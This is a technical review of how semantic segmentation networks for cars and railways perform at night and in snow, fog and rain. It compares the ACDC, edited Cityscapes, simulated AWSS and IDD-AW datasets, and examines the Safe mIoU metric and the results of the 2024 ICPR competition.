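These percentages overestimate the effect of camera and place. Rainy days are dim, and wet roads reflect lights much as roads do at night, so training on rain images also helps the network handle some of the effects of darkness. Training on night images, which come from the same camera and country, raises the snow score by only 8 points. The true effect could be anywhere in this range or outside it, because training on the wrong condition may also lower the score somewhat. But the 35 points that DeepLabv2 loses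 at night should not all be attributed to darkness.

Leta and colleagues report a similar pattern for four small real-time networks. The networks get about 12–14% on ACDC's night validation images when trained only on Cityscapes, and versions trained on ACDC fog, rain or snow get 36–43%. Part of the difference comes from their method, which also trains the networks on artificial fog.

Comparisons between conditions within ACDC are more reliable, since the camera and country stay the same. The five Cityscapes-trained networks score 10 to 17 points lower at night than in snow, and 14 to 25 points lower at night than in rain. However, the night and snow images show different streets with different traffic. The team also mounted the camera in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. The measured effect of snow therefore includes drops, dirt and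 reflections on the glass, as it would for a camera mounted inside a driver's cab.

A tester could now run a Cityscapes-trained network on ACDC's 1,503 labelled clear images and on the matching night images. The difference between the Cityscapes score and the clear ACDC score would come from camera, place and labelling, and the further drop at night would come mainly from darkness. In the same test with snow images, the further drop would also include the effect of the windscreen. The 2021 paper couldn't include this test because its clear images had no labels.

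### Training on night and snow images

Training on all four ACDC conditions raises HRNet from 35.3% to 75.0% mIoU. The table shows its IoU for selected classes before and after the change in training data.

| Class | Night: Cityscapes training | Night: ACDC training | Snow: Cityscapes training | Snow: ACDC training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 37.6 | 72.1 | 39.4 | 83.3 |
| Car | 49.4 | 86.9 | 74.2 | 93.6 |
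| Truck | 6.9 | 18.8 | 13.4 | 71.8 |
| Train | 13.9 | 83.6 | 61.1 | 86.3 |
| Traffic sign | 22.3 | 64.5 | 47.0 | 81.4 |
| Traffic light | 25.6 | 64.9 | 35.6 | 85.1 |
| Sidewalk | 10.1 | 79.0 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 82.7 | 32.5 | 97.7 |
| mIoU | 20.6 | 65.3 | 35.1 | 76.3 |

The images must therefore contain most of the information needed to label these scenes, even at night. The improvement for people matters because HRNet now finds at least 72% of labelled human pixels in the dark, although the people it still misses could be the small and distant ones.

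A better network matters as much as better data for segmenting people. DeepLabv2 scores 44.1% for people at night after training on Cityscapes and 47.6% after training on ACDC, a gain of less than 4 points, compared with 34 for HRNet. A railway that collected thousands of labelled night images could gain little from them if it trained an old or very small network.

The ACDC results for trains cast doubt on the lowest figure in the Siemens paper, PSPNet's 17% for on-rail vehicles in generated night images. PSPNet's training data probably included about 340 dark photographs. The four networks that Sakaridis and colleagues tested had 400 night images as their only ACDC training data, yet they scored between 59% and 81% for trains on real night images. A tram in a lit street is easier to see than a train on an unlit line, and few of the dark RailSem19 images contain a rail vehicle. Still, a difference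 of more than 40 points suggests that the image generator caused a good part of the drop in the Siemens paper.

Trucks are the exception, with HRNet's IoU for them still only 18.8% at night, against 71.8% in snow. DeepLabv3+ gets 8.3% when trained on night images alone, a figure the ACDC paper doesn't discuss. One likely reason is that few trucks drive through towns after dark, so the networks have few examples to learn from and the score is unstable. Without a confusion matrix, we can't tell whether the networks label trucks as buses, which would hardly affect a braking system, or as buildings, which might.

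Sakaridis and colleagues compared the classes in detail for DeepLabv3+, with a separate version trained and tested on each condition.

- Signs have an IoU of 54.4% at night and between 71.7% and 75.9% in the other conditions. Buildings, vegetation and sky also do worst at night, since they are often dark or poorly lit.
- Road and sidewalk do worst in snow, at 91.9% and 70.9%. The team attributes this to confusion between the two, because they look alike under snow.
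- People do worst in fog, at 53.5%, compared with 67.4% at night, 70.8% in rain and 78.2% in snow. Riders and bicycles are also worst in fog.

The team explains the fog results by saying that fog lowers contrast, and that distant people and bicycles cover too few pixels to make up for this. This is plausible, but differences between the scenes could also contribute. Of all four conditions, including rain, snow gives the best result for people. It's hard to see why, unless people stand out against the white ground or happened to be closer to the camera.

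Confusing road with sidewalk can be dangerous, even though the scores for these classes are fairly high. A car that mistakes a snow-covered sidewalk for road may plan a path across it, or may brake needlessly for someone waiting at the kerb because it thinks they are standing in the road. On a railway, the equivalent would be a wrong track mask, which can shift the danger zones of a system like RailSafeNet.

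### The gap that remains at night

Even after training on the whole dataset, all four networks in the ACDC paper do worst at night, scoring 9 to 12 points lower than in snow. The gap is about the same five years later for LiDSeg, a network designed by Leta and colleagues, which scores 64.6% at night and 77.2% in snow on the ACDC test set. Its overall score of 75.1% matches HRNet's with 40% fewer parameters.

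LiDSeg adds a second, small encoder to an existing fast network. First, the encoder processes Cityscapes images with artificial fog, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the clear originals from its output. This trains the encoder to produce features that change little when fog appears. The researchers then remove the decoder and train the rest on ACDC labels. Learned weights, one per feature channel, control how much the second encoder contributes. In a test with one of the networks, leaving out the reconstruction lowered the ACDC validation score from 73.6% to 67.0%.

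Leta and colleagues attribute the weak night result partly to using weights that apply to a whole channel, which suit the even colour changes they measured in fog, rain and snow better than the uneven ones at night. They also say that night images contain less recoverable detail, so learning to reconstruct clear images helps less. The first explanation can't be the main one, because HRNet and the three other networks from 2021 have no such weights and show nearly the same gap.

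On the validation images, LiDSeg looks much worse at night, with an mIoU of 54.9–56.0% depending on the base network, against 72.1–73.8% in snow. Leta and colleagues describe the night figures as below HRNet's, but HRNet's 65.3% comes from the test set, where LiDSeg is less than one point behind. The validation set has only 106 night images, and people seem unusually difficult to segment in them. LiDSeg versions with an mIoU of about 55% have an IoU of only 39–41% for people at night, compared with about 70% in snow. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that darkness lowers the IoU for people by about 30 points, whereas HRNet's test scores suggest a drop of 11.

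If a gap remains after training on night images, the training set may be too small or the images may lack the necessary information. Some evidence suggests the set is too small. DeepLabv2 scored 47.1% over all conditions with 100 labelled ACDC images, 49.3% with 200 and 55.3% with all 1,600, a gain of about two points per doubling with no sign of levelling off. Only 400 of the 1,600 images show night scenes. Adding the 1,200 daytime images raised night scores by at most 3 points for the four 2021 networks and by up to 12 points for the small LiDSeg networks. Larger networks would probably need more night images in particular.

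ACDC provides unusually direct evidence for the second explanation, because its labels record which pixels annotators couldn't identify from the image alone. Sakaridis and colleagues calculated what each network would score if it were credited for marking exactly these pixels as "invalid". DeepLabv3+'s score rises from 59.2% to 67.1% at night but only from 70.5% to 72.0% in snow, which shrinks the gap between the two conditions from 11.3 to 4.9 points. The gap shrinks from 10.3 to 2.9 points for RefineNet and from 11.4 to 3.7 for DeepLabv2. More than half of the remaining night deficit therefore lies in regions that a person couldn't identify from the image either.

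The result varies greatly between classes. The following scores are for DeepLabv3+, trained separately on each condition.

| Class | Night–snow gap, normal scoring | Gap with credit for unidentifiable pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 15.9 | −0.5 |
| Sky | 13.4 | −0.9 |
| Traffic sign | 20.1 | 14.9 |
| Person | 10.8 | 9.0 |

For sky and vegetation, the gap disappears. A black area above a street could be trees or sky, and more training on single images can do little more than improve the network's guesses. For people, the credit closes less than 2 points of the 11-point gap. Annotators could see nearly all the labelled human pixels in the night images, yet the network still did worse on people at night than in snow. Either the people in the night scenes are smaller or partly hidden, or the network fails to use information that is in the picture. In the second case, a better network or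 more night images should help.

This encouraging interpretation applies only to people the annotators found. Most ACDC scenes are urban, with street lamps and shop windows. On an unlit railway line, more people would probably be invisible to both the camera and the annotators.

To abstain in dark regions, a network needs a measure of when it can't identify them, and the ordinary class probabilities are a poor one. When the team used the highest class probability at each pixel as the confidence measure and averaged the score over all possible thresholds, DeepLabv3+ got 59.1% at night, about the same as without a confidence measure. In snow, its score fell from 70.5% to 67.9%. A network that the team trained to predict the invalid regions scored 52.0% over all conditions, compared with 53.0% when it treated every pixel as certain. The earlier gain of 3 points on Dark Zurich relied on choosing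 the best threshold, but a developer would have to set the threshold in advance, and it may not suit other streets.

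## The same street scenes edited into night and snow

Comparing Cityscapes with ACDC mixes the effect of darkness or snow with differences in camera, streets and labelling. Editing daytime photographs to show night or snow avoids this because, as in the Siemens test, the scene, camera and labels stay the same. Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024), in *Cityscape-Adverse*, edited Cityscapes this way and found the largest losses in snow. On real photographs, the same networks lose far more at night.

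### How the editor works

Suryanto and colleagues used CosXLEdit, a diffusion model that edits a photograph according to a written instruction such as "change to night scene with lights on". The model works from the photograph and needs no label map, so unlike the Siemens generator, it can preserve a person whom the annotators overlooked. However, it can also alter any pixel, so the edited picture may no longer match the labels.

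The team made eight versions of each of Cityscapes' 2,975 training and 500 validation images: rain, fog, spring, autumn, snow, sunshine, night and dawn. They then checked the validation images and discarded any in which the weather was unconvincing or the edit had changed the layout. Layout mattered more, so they kept images with odd colours if a viewer could still easily recognise the main objects. They rejected 12 of the 500 snow images, 22 fog images and no night images.

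Suryanto and colleagues report only IoU. Cityscapes labels also separate individuals, so a tester could measure missed people directly by counting the pedestrians the network finds in the original image but not in the night version.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

The team tested six networks trained on ordinary Cityscapes images. Three are convolutional networks, which compute each feature from a small area of the image that grows with each layer. The other three are transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. The table gives the mIoU in percent.

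| Network | Type | Original | Sunny | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | Convolutional | 79.6 | 42.6 | 47.4 | 22.3 |
| ICNet | Convolutional | 76.3 | 54.7 | 61.2 | 27.0 |
| DDRNet | Convolutional | 80.0 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 30.2 |
| SegFormer | Transformer | 76.5 | 57.9 | 63.4 | 46.9 |
| SETR | Transformer | 77.6 | 61.9 | 70.3 | 61.4 |
| Mask2Former | Transformer | 82.6 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 62.8 |
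| Average | | 78.8 | 55.6 | 61.7 | 41.8 |

On average, the convolutional networks lose 52 points in snow and 23 at night, while the transformers lose 22 and 11. Size explains some of the difference, because SETR is a very large network that processes less than one image every two seconds, while ICNet processes 20 per second. But the SegFormer tested is the smallest of its family and still beats every convolutional network in snow by more than 16 points. At night, it leads ICNet by only two points. The case for transformers is therefore much stronger in the edited snow than in the edited night.

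The sunny scores are a reason to doubt the size of these losses. Cityscapes already consists of daylight images, yet the networks lose 23 points on average when the images are edited to look sunnier, more than when they are edited into night scenes. A good part of that loss probably comes from the editing, because the same networks average 60.6% on ACDC's real clear-weather images, which come from a different camera and country, and only 55.6% on the edited sunny ones. Suryanto and colleagues count sunshine among the hardest conditions, and hard shadows may well confuse a network trained mostly under cloudy skies.

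### People, riders, signs and trains

The spring version is the mildest edit and serves as a rough baseline for the others. The next table shows the IoU for each class, averaged over the six networks.

| Class | Spring | Sunny | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 73.3 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 57.4 |
| Rider | 56.6 | 41.4 | 50.3 | 33.8 |
| Traffic sign | 72.3 | 49.9 | 64.2 | 47.5 |
| Train | 66.9 | 35.6 | 53.5 | 35.0 |

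Even the spring edit lowers scores. The score for signs drops about 7 points from 79.1% on the original photographs, and the score for riders drops about 6 points from 62.9%.

The edited darkness barely affects the segmentation of people, who score less than two points lower at night than in spring, but trains score 13 points lower. Signs and trains score about the same in snow as in sunshine, so it is doubtful that snow causes their low scores. People and riders score 8 points lower in snow than in sunshine, which is some evidence that snow makes them harder to segment. However, the editor may also draw people worse in snow, because Suryanto and colleagues found winter images in which parts of bodies were missing.

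### Labels for people who are no longer there

If the editor paints over a pedestrian but the label stays, a network that correctly classifies the spot as road scores worse than one that wrongly classifies it as a person. In one of the rejected fog images, people had vanished. In others, part of a person had turned into mist while the rest stayed sharp.

Editing is most likely to alter small figures. CosXLEdit belongs to a family of models that compress each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one cell before editing the image. A distant pedestrian 5 pixels wide is narrower than a block, so the editor has to redraw them from very little information. An inspector who judges the scene as a whole could easily overlook the change.

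A few erased people can distort a low miss rate considerably. If the editor erases a share e of all people and the network misses a share m of the rest, the test shows a miss rate of

e + (1 − e) · m

If the editor erases 3% of objects and the network misses 5% of the rest, the apparent miss rate is 7.9%. If the network misses only 1% of the rest, the apparent rate is 4%, and most of the apparent misses are objects the editor erased.

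Filtering introduces the opposite error. Suryanto and colleagues kept only images whose main objects were easy to recognise, so the test may leave out scenes in which people are hard to see. Every night image passed, which is suspicious because annotators of Dark Zurich could not identify a fifth of the labelled pixels from the real night images alone. The image editor starts from a well-lit photograph and apparently keeps the people in it visible.

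Automatic filters have a similar weakness. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, give their editor the label map as an extra guide to keep shapes in place. They then run a separate segmentation network on the edited image and drop every pixel whose loss is more than twice the average for its class, or less than half. If the average loss for people is 0.3, the upper limit removes every pixel labelled "person" that the network gives less than a 55% probability of being one. This removes pedestrians the editor erased, but also people who are still in the picture and whom the network can barely detect. Since networks often fail on the same people, the filtered test would make other networks look safer than they are.

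Yin and colleagues included the control missing from the Siemens experiment. They passed images through the editor without asking for any change and scored 13 networks on the output. The average mIoU fell from 84.4% to 83.2% on one dataset and from 44.6% to 43.9% on another, so redrawing alone can lower accuracy only slightly. But these tests used only images in which one object fills more than a fifth of the frame, so the result is weak evidence about distant pedestrians.

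### Edited images compared with real ones

Suryanto and colleagues also ran the six networks on real images from the ACDC validation set. The table compares the average mIoU, with the change from clear images in brackets.

| Images | Clear | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, original and edited | 78.8 | 61.7 (−17) | 41.8 (−37) |
| ACDC, real | 60.6 | 22.6 (−38) | 49.1 (−12) |

All six networks do worse in snow than at night on the edited images, but the reverse is true on the real ones. The performance loss at night is less than half as large on the edited images as on the real ones, while the loss in snow is about three times as large.

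ACDC's night validation images may be somewhat too hard to be a fair test. DeepLabV3+ scores 12.2% on them, while Sakaridis and colleagues measured 25.0% for their version on the larger test set. Even if the choice of images explained the whole 13-point difference, the average loss at night would still be about 25 points.

Scores fall by 18 points from clear Cityscapes images to clear ACDC images. Compared with clear ACDC images, they are another 38 points lower in darkness and 12 points lower in snow, including the effect of the windscreen. So camera, place and labelling account for about a third of the total loss at night and more than half of the loss in snow.

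Some class scores help explain the mismatch. The networks still score 61% for sky in the edited night scenes, whereas none of the five networks in the ACDC paper exceeded 7% on real nights. The edited skies are probably closer to dusk. The edited snow on the ground seems more realistic, at least in its effect on the networks. The score for terrain falls to 5.4% in the edited snow and was between 0% and 4.1% in real snow.

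Other image-editing methods also struggle with darkness. Yin and colleagues used FID to compare edited Cityscapes images with ACDC, and their night images were the least similar, scoring 187 compared with 151 for snow. An older GAN-based method did better at night, with 154. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used four newer image generators to edit 40 clear-weather ACDC photographs. Three vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, judged the results. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate, while night remained difficult.

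### Predicting which network does best

An edited test set can rank networks correctly even if it misestimates how much performance they lose in real conditions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this for simple image filters, which overlay snowflakes or change the brightness without redrawing the scene. They scored many Cityscapes-trained networks on filtered Cityscapes images and on ACDC. Suryanto and colleagues do not report the correlation between scores on edited and real images, but their tables contain the scores needed to calculate it for the six networks.

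| Test images | Correlation with real night scores | Correlation with real snow scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Cityscapes, six networks | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| Simple filters (Agnihotri and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Images generated from label maps (Loiseau and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Edited photographs, six networks | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The ordinary Cityscapes score doesn't help choose among these six networks for night or snow. The edited images are a much better guide, but with only six networks the correlations are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.98 for night and from 0.70 to nearly 1 for snow.

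The filters' poor result at night isn't surprising, because the standard brightness filter makes images lighter. The snow filter does well even though its output doesn't look much like real snow. All these correlations are for mIoU, and none of the studies tests whether edited images predict which network misses the fewest people.

Suryanto and colleagues also trained networks on the edited images. This raised the average night score on ACDC from 15.8% to 34.6% for the convolutional networks and from 29.3% to 40.4% for the transformers, while snow scores rose by about 5 points. The edited nights must therefore resemble real ones in some useful way. But training convolutional networks on images made with the method of Loiseau and colleagues lowered their score over the four bad conditions from 43.3% to 30.0%, even though such images had worked well for ranking networks.

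### Simulated weather and the cost in clear conditions

Simulators avoid the problem of erased people. Kerim, Chamone and colleagues used a simulator to make AWSS, a set of 1,250 street images in clear weather, rain, fog and snow, by day and at night (*Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions*, 2022). Some of the street lamps flicker or are switched off. The set has 10 classes, including people and signs but not riders or trains.

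The team first tested four networks trained on Cityscapes, then trained them further on AWSS. The table gives the mIoU in percent before and after the additional training. The scores cover only 10 classes, so they aren't comparable with those for all 19.

| Network | ACDC night | ACDC snow | ACDC overall | Clear Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 17 → 19 | 36 → 47 | 35 → 39 | 78 → 59 |
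| HRNet | 9 → 14 | 41 → 35 | 35 → 36 | 75 → 51 |
| DANet | 21 → 26 | 44 → 48 | 42 → 45 | 82 → 74 |
| PSPNet | 20 → 18 | 43 → 46 | 41 → 43 | 86 → 86 |

Before the extra training, the networks scored 61 to 66 points lower on ACDC's night images than on Cityscapes, and 34 to 43 points lower in snow. The training raised the overall ACDC scores by only 1 to 4 points, and it lowered three of the four networks' clear-weather scores by 8 to 24 points. HRNet got worse in snow and PSPNet got worse at night, although Kerim and colleagues write that the networks generally improved in every condition.

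Changing how DeepLabV3+ is trained reduced the loss in performance. Training alternates between batches of real Cityscapes images and simulated ones, and adjusts the main part of the encoder only on the simulated batches. Two small extra branches learn to identify the weather and to tell day from night, which pushes the encoder towards features that carry this information. The network scores 49% on ACDC and 75% on Cityscapes. Mixing real and simulated images without the two branches gave 35% on ACDC, no better than training on Cityscapes alone, so most of the gain seems to depend on the branches.

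The new network still segments people poorly, with an IoU of 32% over all ACDC conditions, up from 24% for the original DeepLabV3+. Night is still its worst condition, at 27% mIoU.

The loss in clear weather is common but avoidable. Yin and colleagues' two networks lost 4 to 5 points on Cityscapes after training on edited images. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, a network trained on real clear ACDC images and generated images improved by 2.7 points at night and 3.2 in clear weather. The starting network was much stronger than Yin and colleagues' networks, which may be one reason its clear-weather performance didn't drop.

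### Checking an edited test for missed people

A claim about missed people needs checks on individual people as well as on whole images. One approach is to have someone who cannot see the labels look for a random sample of labelled people in the edited pictures. If nobody is missing from a sample of 300, the 3/n rule would show that the editor erases at most about 1% of people. With a sample of 3,000, the limit would be about 0.1%. Distant people need a separate sample, because a mixed one could consist mostly of large figures that the editor handles well.

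Checking the network's misses takes less work. Suppose it misses 60 of 1,000 people in the edited images. A checker looks at those 60, mixed with 60 that the network found so that the checker can't guess which is which. If 25 of the missed people are no longer in the picture, but all 60 of the found people are still there, the miss rate falls from 6% to 35 in 975, or 3.6%.

The checker should also record people who disappeared into darkness separately from those the editor replaced with road or wall. Darkness that hides a person is a real danger on the street, even if no camera could have captured them. But nobody can tell from an edited image whether a real camera would also have failed to capture them.

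Vision-language models could do a first round of checks cheaply. Ruck and colleagues used one to check whether the edit preserved the objects in the scene, but they have not yet compared its answers with human judgments. A model that judges the whole picture may also fail to detect that a person 20 pixels tall is missing.

With such checks, an edited test can support the claim that a network misses particular people whom a human can still see, and that one network misses more of them than another. But current night edits leave people much easier to see than real darkness does, so a railway or carmaker that wants to show its network rarely misses people at night still needs real night images.

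## Scoring dangerous confusions with the IDD-AW dataset and Safe mIoU

Ordinary mIoU treats all confusions alike, so a network that labels a pedestrian as road can score as well as one that labels the same pedestrian as a rider. In *IDD-AW*, Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023) propose Safe mIoU, which penalizes some confusions more than others, and test it on street images from India. One of their networks has an mIoU of 62% in low light but a Safe mIoU of 46%. In snow, the two scores are 49% and 23%. Safe mIoU still counts pixels, though, and its penalties depend on how similar two classes are in meaning, which can be a poor guide to whether a vehicle would brake.

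### Images from Indian roads

IDD-AW contains 5,000 pairs of colour and near-infrared images, with 1,500 pairs each from rain and fog and 1,000 each from low light and snow. A prism in the camera splits the light between two sensors, one for visible wavelengths (400 to 670 nanometres) and one for near-infrared (740 to 1,000 nanometres, just beyond red). Both sensors record the same view at the same moment, so one set of labels fits both images.

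The IDD-AW team looked for "unstructured" traffic, in which cars, trucks, auto-rickshaws, motorcycles, pedestrians and animals share the road unpredictably. More than 300 images contain over 20 road users each. Annotators needed 1.5 to 2.5 hours per image. The team put each of the 202 driving sequences entirely in either the training set or the test set, so the test set doesn't contain near-copies of training images.

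The dataset is less suited to measuring how much darkness or snow reduces accuracy. According to the project page by Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2024), the team photographed snow in the hills of Manali and fog in Delhi and Ooty, and also recorded on highways in Hyderabad, so the scenery changes along with the weather. The dataset also has no matching clear-weather images, and the closest substitute is the older India Driving Dataset (IDD), which has more than 10,000 images from clear daylight and the same classes. The team doesn't define "low light", which may include dusk as well as night.

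### How the penalty works

The classes form a tree with four levels. The top level has 7 groups, including living things, vehicles and roadside objects, and the lowest has 30 classes. The tree distance d between two classes is half the number of steps on the shortest path between them. Truck and bus have the same parent, so their distance is 1. Person and rider are both living things but have different parents, so their distance is 2. Sidewalk and motorcycle belong to different top-level groups, so their distance is 3.

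The tester then chooses which classes are critical. For each class c, the safe IoU is

Safe IoU(c) = IoU(c) − Σ [d(c, s) / n] · [M(c, s) / U(c)]

where M(c, s) is the number of pixels of class c that the network labelled as s, U(c) is the denominator of the ordinary IoU for class c, and n is the number of levels in the tree. If c is critical, the sum runs over all other classes s. If c isn't critical, it runs only over the critical classes. Safe mIoU is the unweighted mean of the safe IoU over all classes. It can range from −1 to 1, and it equals the ordinary mIoU if no class is critical.

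A missed pixel of a critical class therefore lowers the score twice. It is absent from the numerator of the IoU, and the formula then subtracts up to the same amount again.

Two inconsistencies matter to anyone reusing the metric. The paper's text gives the distance between person and rider as 1, but its diagram and the *Supplementary Material for IDD-AW* (2024) give 2. The paper also describes a tree with four levels, but dividing by n = 4 with a largest distance of 3 would prevent any class from scoring below −75%, and bicycles in snow score −99%. The software evidently divides by 3, perhaps because the team scored 26 classes instead of all 30 at the lowest level.

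The list of critical classes is ambiguous too. By default it contains traffic participants (living things and vehicles) and roadside objects, but the paper also describes it as everything except sky and far objects, which would add road and sidewalk. Sidewalk in fog has an ordinary IoU of 24% and a safe IoU of −48%, and such a large penalty fits the longer list better.

### Two models with the same mIoU

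Suppose an image contains 100 pixels each of road, person and rider. Two models label all the road and rider pixels correctly but mislabel half the person pixels. Model A labels those 50 pixels as road, and model B labels them as rider.

| Class | A: IoU | A: safe IoU | B: IoU | B: safe IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Road | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rider | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
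| Mean | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

For model A, the safe IoU for people is 0.50 − (3/3) · (50/100) = 0. For model B, it is 0.50 − (2/3) · (50/100) = 0.17. Both results are the same whether or not road is critical, because neither model mislabels any road pixels.

Safe mIoU ranks the models correctly, but their scores are only about 5 points apart. A car using model A might drive into a pedestrian, while one using model B would presumably brake, even though it mistakes the pedestrian for a rider. If the distance between person and rider were 1, as in the paper's text, model B would score 0.67, and the difference would be twice as large.

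### Scores by condition

Shaik and colleagues tested InternImage, a convolutional network that was among the best on street scenes at the time. The table gives the mIoU, in percent, of the larger of two versions on the IDD-AW test images.

| Training images | Rain | Fog | Low light | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 46 | 45 | 42 | 43 | 46 |
| ACDC | 47 | 51 | 42 | 38 | 48 |
| IDD | 52 | 55 | 50 | 33 | 54 |
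| IDD-AW, colour | 62 | 64 | 62 | 53 | 64 |
| IDD-AW, near-infrared | 61 | 58 | 57 | 51 | 61 |
| IDD-AW, both | 66 | 65 | 63 | 53 | 67 |

The IDD row gives the best estimate of how much a daytime model degrades in low light and snow, because the country and the classes stay the same. This model scores 73% on IDD's own test images, 50% in low light and 33% in snow. The different camera and locations probably cause some of the loss. Training on IDD-AW recovers 12 points in low light and 20 in snow. The Cityscapes and ACDC rows aren't directly comparable with the others, because those datasets have fewer classes.

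Snow is the worst condition after training on IDD-AW, whereas night was the worst for every network in the ACDC paper. The hills of Manali, where the snow images were taken, may explain part of this. Versions trained only on rain, fog or low light scored 29% or 30% in snow, but they had never been trained on snow or on those hills.

Safe mIoU makes the gap between snow and the other conditions look larger. The supplement gives these scores, in percent, for the smaller version of the network, trained on colour images.

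| Condition | mIoU | Safe mIoU, only traffic participants critical | Safe mIoU, default list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 61.2 | 55.7 | 45.1 |
| Fog | 64.0 | 57.5 | 46.7 |
| Low light | 61.7 | 57.4 | 46.3 |
| Snow | 49.2 | 38.5 | 23.3 |

With the default list, the penalty is about 15 points in low light and 26 in snow. This doesn't necessarily mean confusions in snow are more dangerous, because a network that makes more mistakes incurs more penalties of every kind. Rare classes also distort the average. For bicycles in snow, the larger network has an IoU of zero and a safe IoU of −99%. With at most 23 classes present in the snow images, bicycles alone lower the Safe mIoU by about 4 points, although the test set may contain only a few of them.

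Safe mIoU can also rank individual images differently from mIoU. In the supplement, a rainy scene has a higher mIoU than a low-light scene (39.0% against 36.2%) but a far lower Safe mIoU (8.2% against 26.4%), because the network confused a car, a bike and a rider in the rainy scene with classes from other groups.

### Missed human pixels

The class scores contain something more useful than the average. The penalty weight is never above 1, so the difference between IoU and safe IoU can't exceed the missed pixels' share of the union. This puts an upper limit on recall:

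recall ≤ IoU / (2 · IoU − safe IoU)

With the IoU as the lower limit, this brackets the share of human pixels that the larger network misses.

| Condition | IoU for people | Safe IoU for people | Human pixels missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 48% | 15% | 41–52% |
| Fog | 62% | 41% | 25–38% |
| Low light | 73% | 60% | 15–27% |
| Snow | 80% | 70% | 11–20% |

The IoU for people is higher in snow than in low light, as it was in ACDC, even though snow has the lowest mIoU. It is surprisingly low in rain. The IoU for people across all four conditions combined is 76%, so the rain images probably contain few human pixels, and a handful of scenes could determine the rain score.

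### The 2024 competition

The dataset's makers ran a competition to raise Safe mIoU scores at the pattern recognition conference ICPR in 2024. Shaik, Nagar and colleagues (2024) report in *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* that 34 teams registered and 8 made a final submission. The organisers mixed the test images and removed all weather information, and the report gives no scores by condition.

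| Entry | Near-infrared | mIoU | Safe mIoU, only traffic participants critical | Safe mIoU, default list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KweenCoders | Yes | 68.3 | 64.7 | 55.1 |
| SixthSenseSegmentation | No | 68.5 | 63.5 | 52.1 |
| SemSeggers | Yes | 67.6 | 62.2 | 51.6 |
| Organisers' baseline | Yes | 67.3 | 62.3 | 51.5 |
| Organisers' baseline | No | 64.7 | 60.6 | 51.3 |

The report mistakenly reverses the headings of the last two columns. Adding critical classes can only add penalties, so the longer list must give the lower score. With the headings swapped, the colour-only baseline also agrees with the 60% and 51% in the 2023 paper.

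KweenCoders merged each colour and near-infrared pair into one clearer image. They trained SegFormer first on IDD and then on IDD-AW, with a loss that was half cross-entropy and half Dice loss, which rewards overlap between the prediction and the ground truth. According to the report, the team refined its loss to do better on Safe mIoU, but neither half includes the tree distance. SixthSenseSegmentation used only colour images and trained a Mask2Former network on Cityscapes, IDD and IDD-AW in turn. SemSeggers used near-infrared to remove noise from the colour images and did not include Safe mIoU in their loss. So none of the three winning teams seems to have trained directly on the metric, and it is unclear how much that would help.

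KweenCoders came slightly behind SixthSenseSegmentation on mIoU but led by 3 points on Safe mIoU with the default list, so Safe mIoU does separate models with nearly equal mIoU. It is unclear how far to trust a difference of this size. On the public leaderboard from IIIT Hyderabad, the institute behind the competition, an entry with the same mIoU as SixthSenseSegmentation has a Safe mIoU of 54.5%, which matches neither figure in the report, and KweenCoders don't appear there.

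The large safety gains that the report also credits to the top teams on sidewalks, signs and traffic lights may come from a difference in scoring. The baseline's safe IoU for sidewalk was 32 points below its IoU, while for SixthSenseSegmentation the two were equal. The most likely explanation is that the organisers treated only traffic participants as critical when they scored the teams, but copied the baseline's scores from the 2023 paper, which used the default list. People are critical on both lists, so the scores for that class are comparable. SemSeggers made a real improvement there, with a safe IoU of 72% compared with 64% for the baseline.

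### What near-infrared adds

Near-infrared light passes through haze somewhat better than visible light and often gives more contrast. But people reflect it and emit hardly any, so a near-infrared camera, unlike a thermal camera, needs a lamp or some other source at night.

In the 2023 experiment, stacking the near-infrared image on the colour image raised the mIoU of the larger network from 64% to 67%. Most of that gain came from rain, where the score rose by 4 points, compared with 1 point in low light and none in snow. The smaller network gained 4 points in snow and none in low light, so the benefit is uncertain in snow and small at best in low light.

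Little of the gain from near-infrared in the competition baselines concerns dangerous confusions. Near-infrared raised the mIoU by 2.6 points and the Safe mIoU for traffic participants by 1.7, but the Safe mIoU with the default list rose by only 0.2. Shaik and colleagues cite the two near-infrared entries in the top three as evidence of its value for safety. But those teams also used different networks and training from the others, so the baselines are the better comparison.

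*HSI-Road Relabeled* (2026), a newer experiment on another dataset, found a similar benefit for ordinary accuracy. Stacking near-infrared on colour raised the mIoU of five out of six networks by 1.2 to 3.5 points, while near-infrared alone did worse than colour in four of them. *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation* (2025) tested short-wave infrared, at wavelengths above 1,000 nanometres, and reported better detection and segmentation in harsh weather. Neither paper tested Safe mIoU, whose latest published use seems to be the 2024 competition.

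### Similar classes and dangerous mistakes

The tree groups classes by what they are. Person and car belong to different top-level groups, so labelling a pedestrian as a car gets the same full penalty as labelling the pedestrian as road. The second mistake is much more dangerous, because a vehicle would brake for a car in its path. The distance is also the same in both directions, although mistaking a person for road can kill somebody and the reverse usually causes an unnecessary stop.

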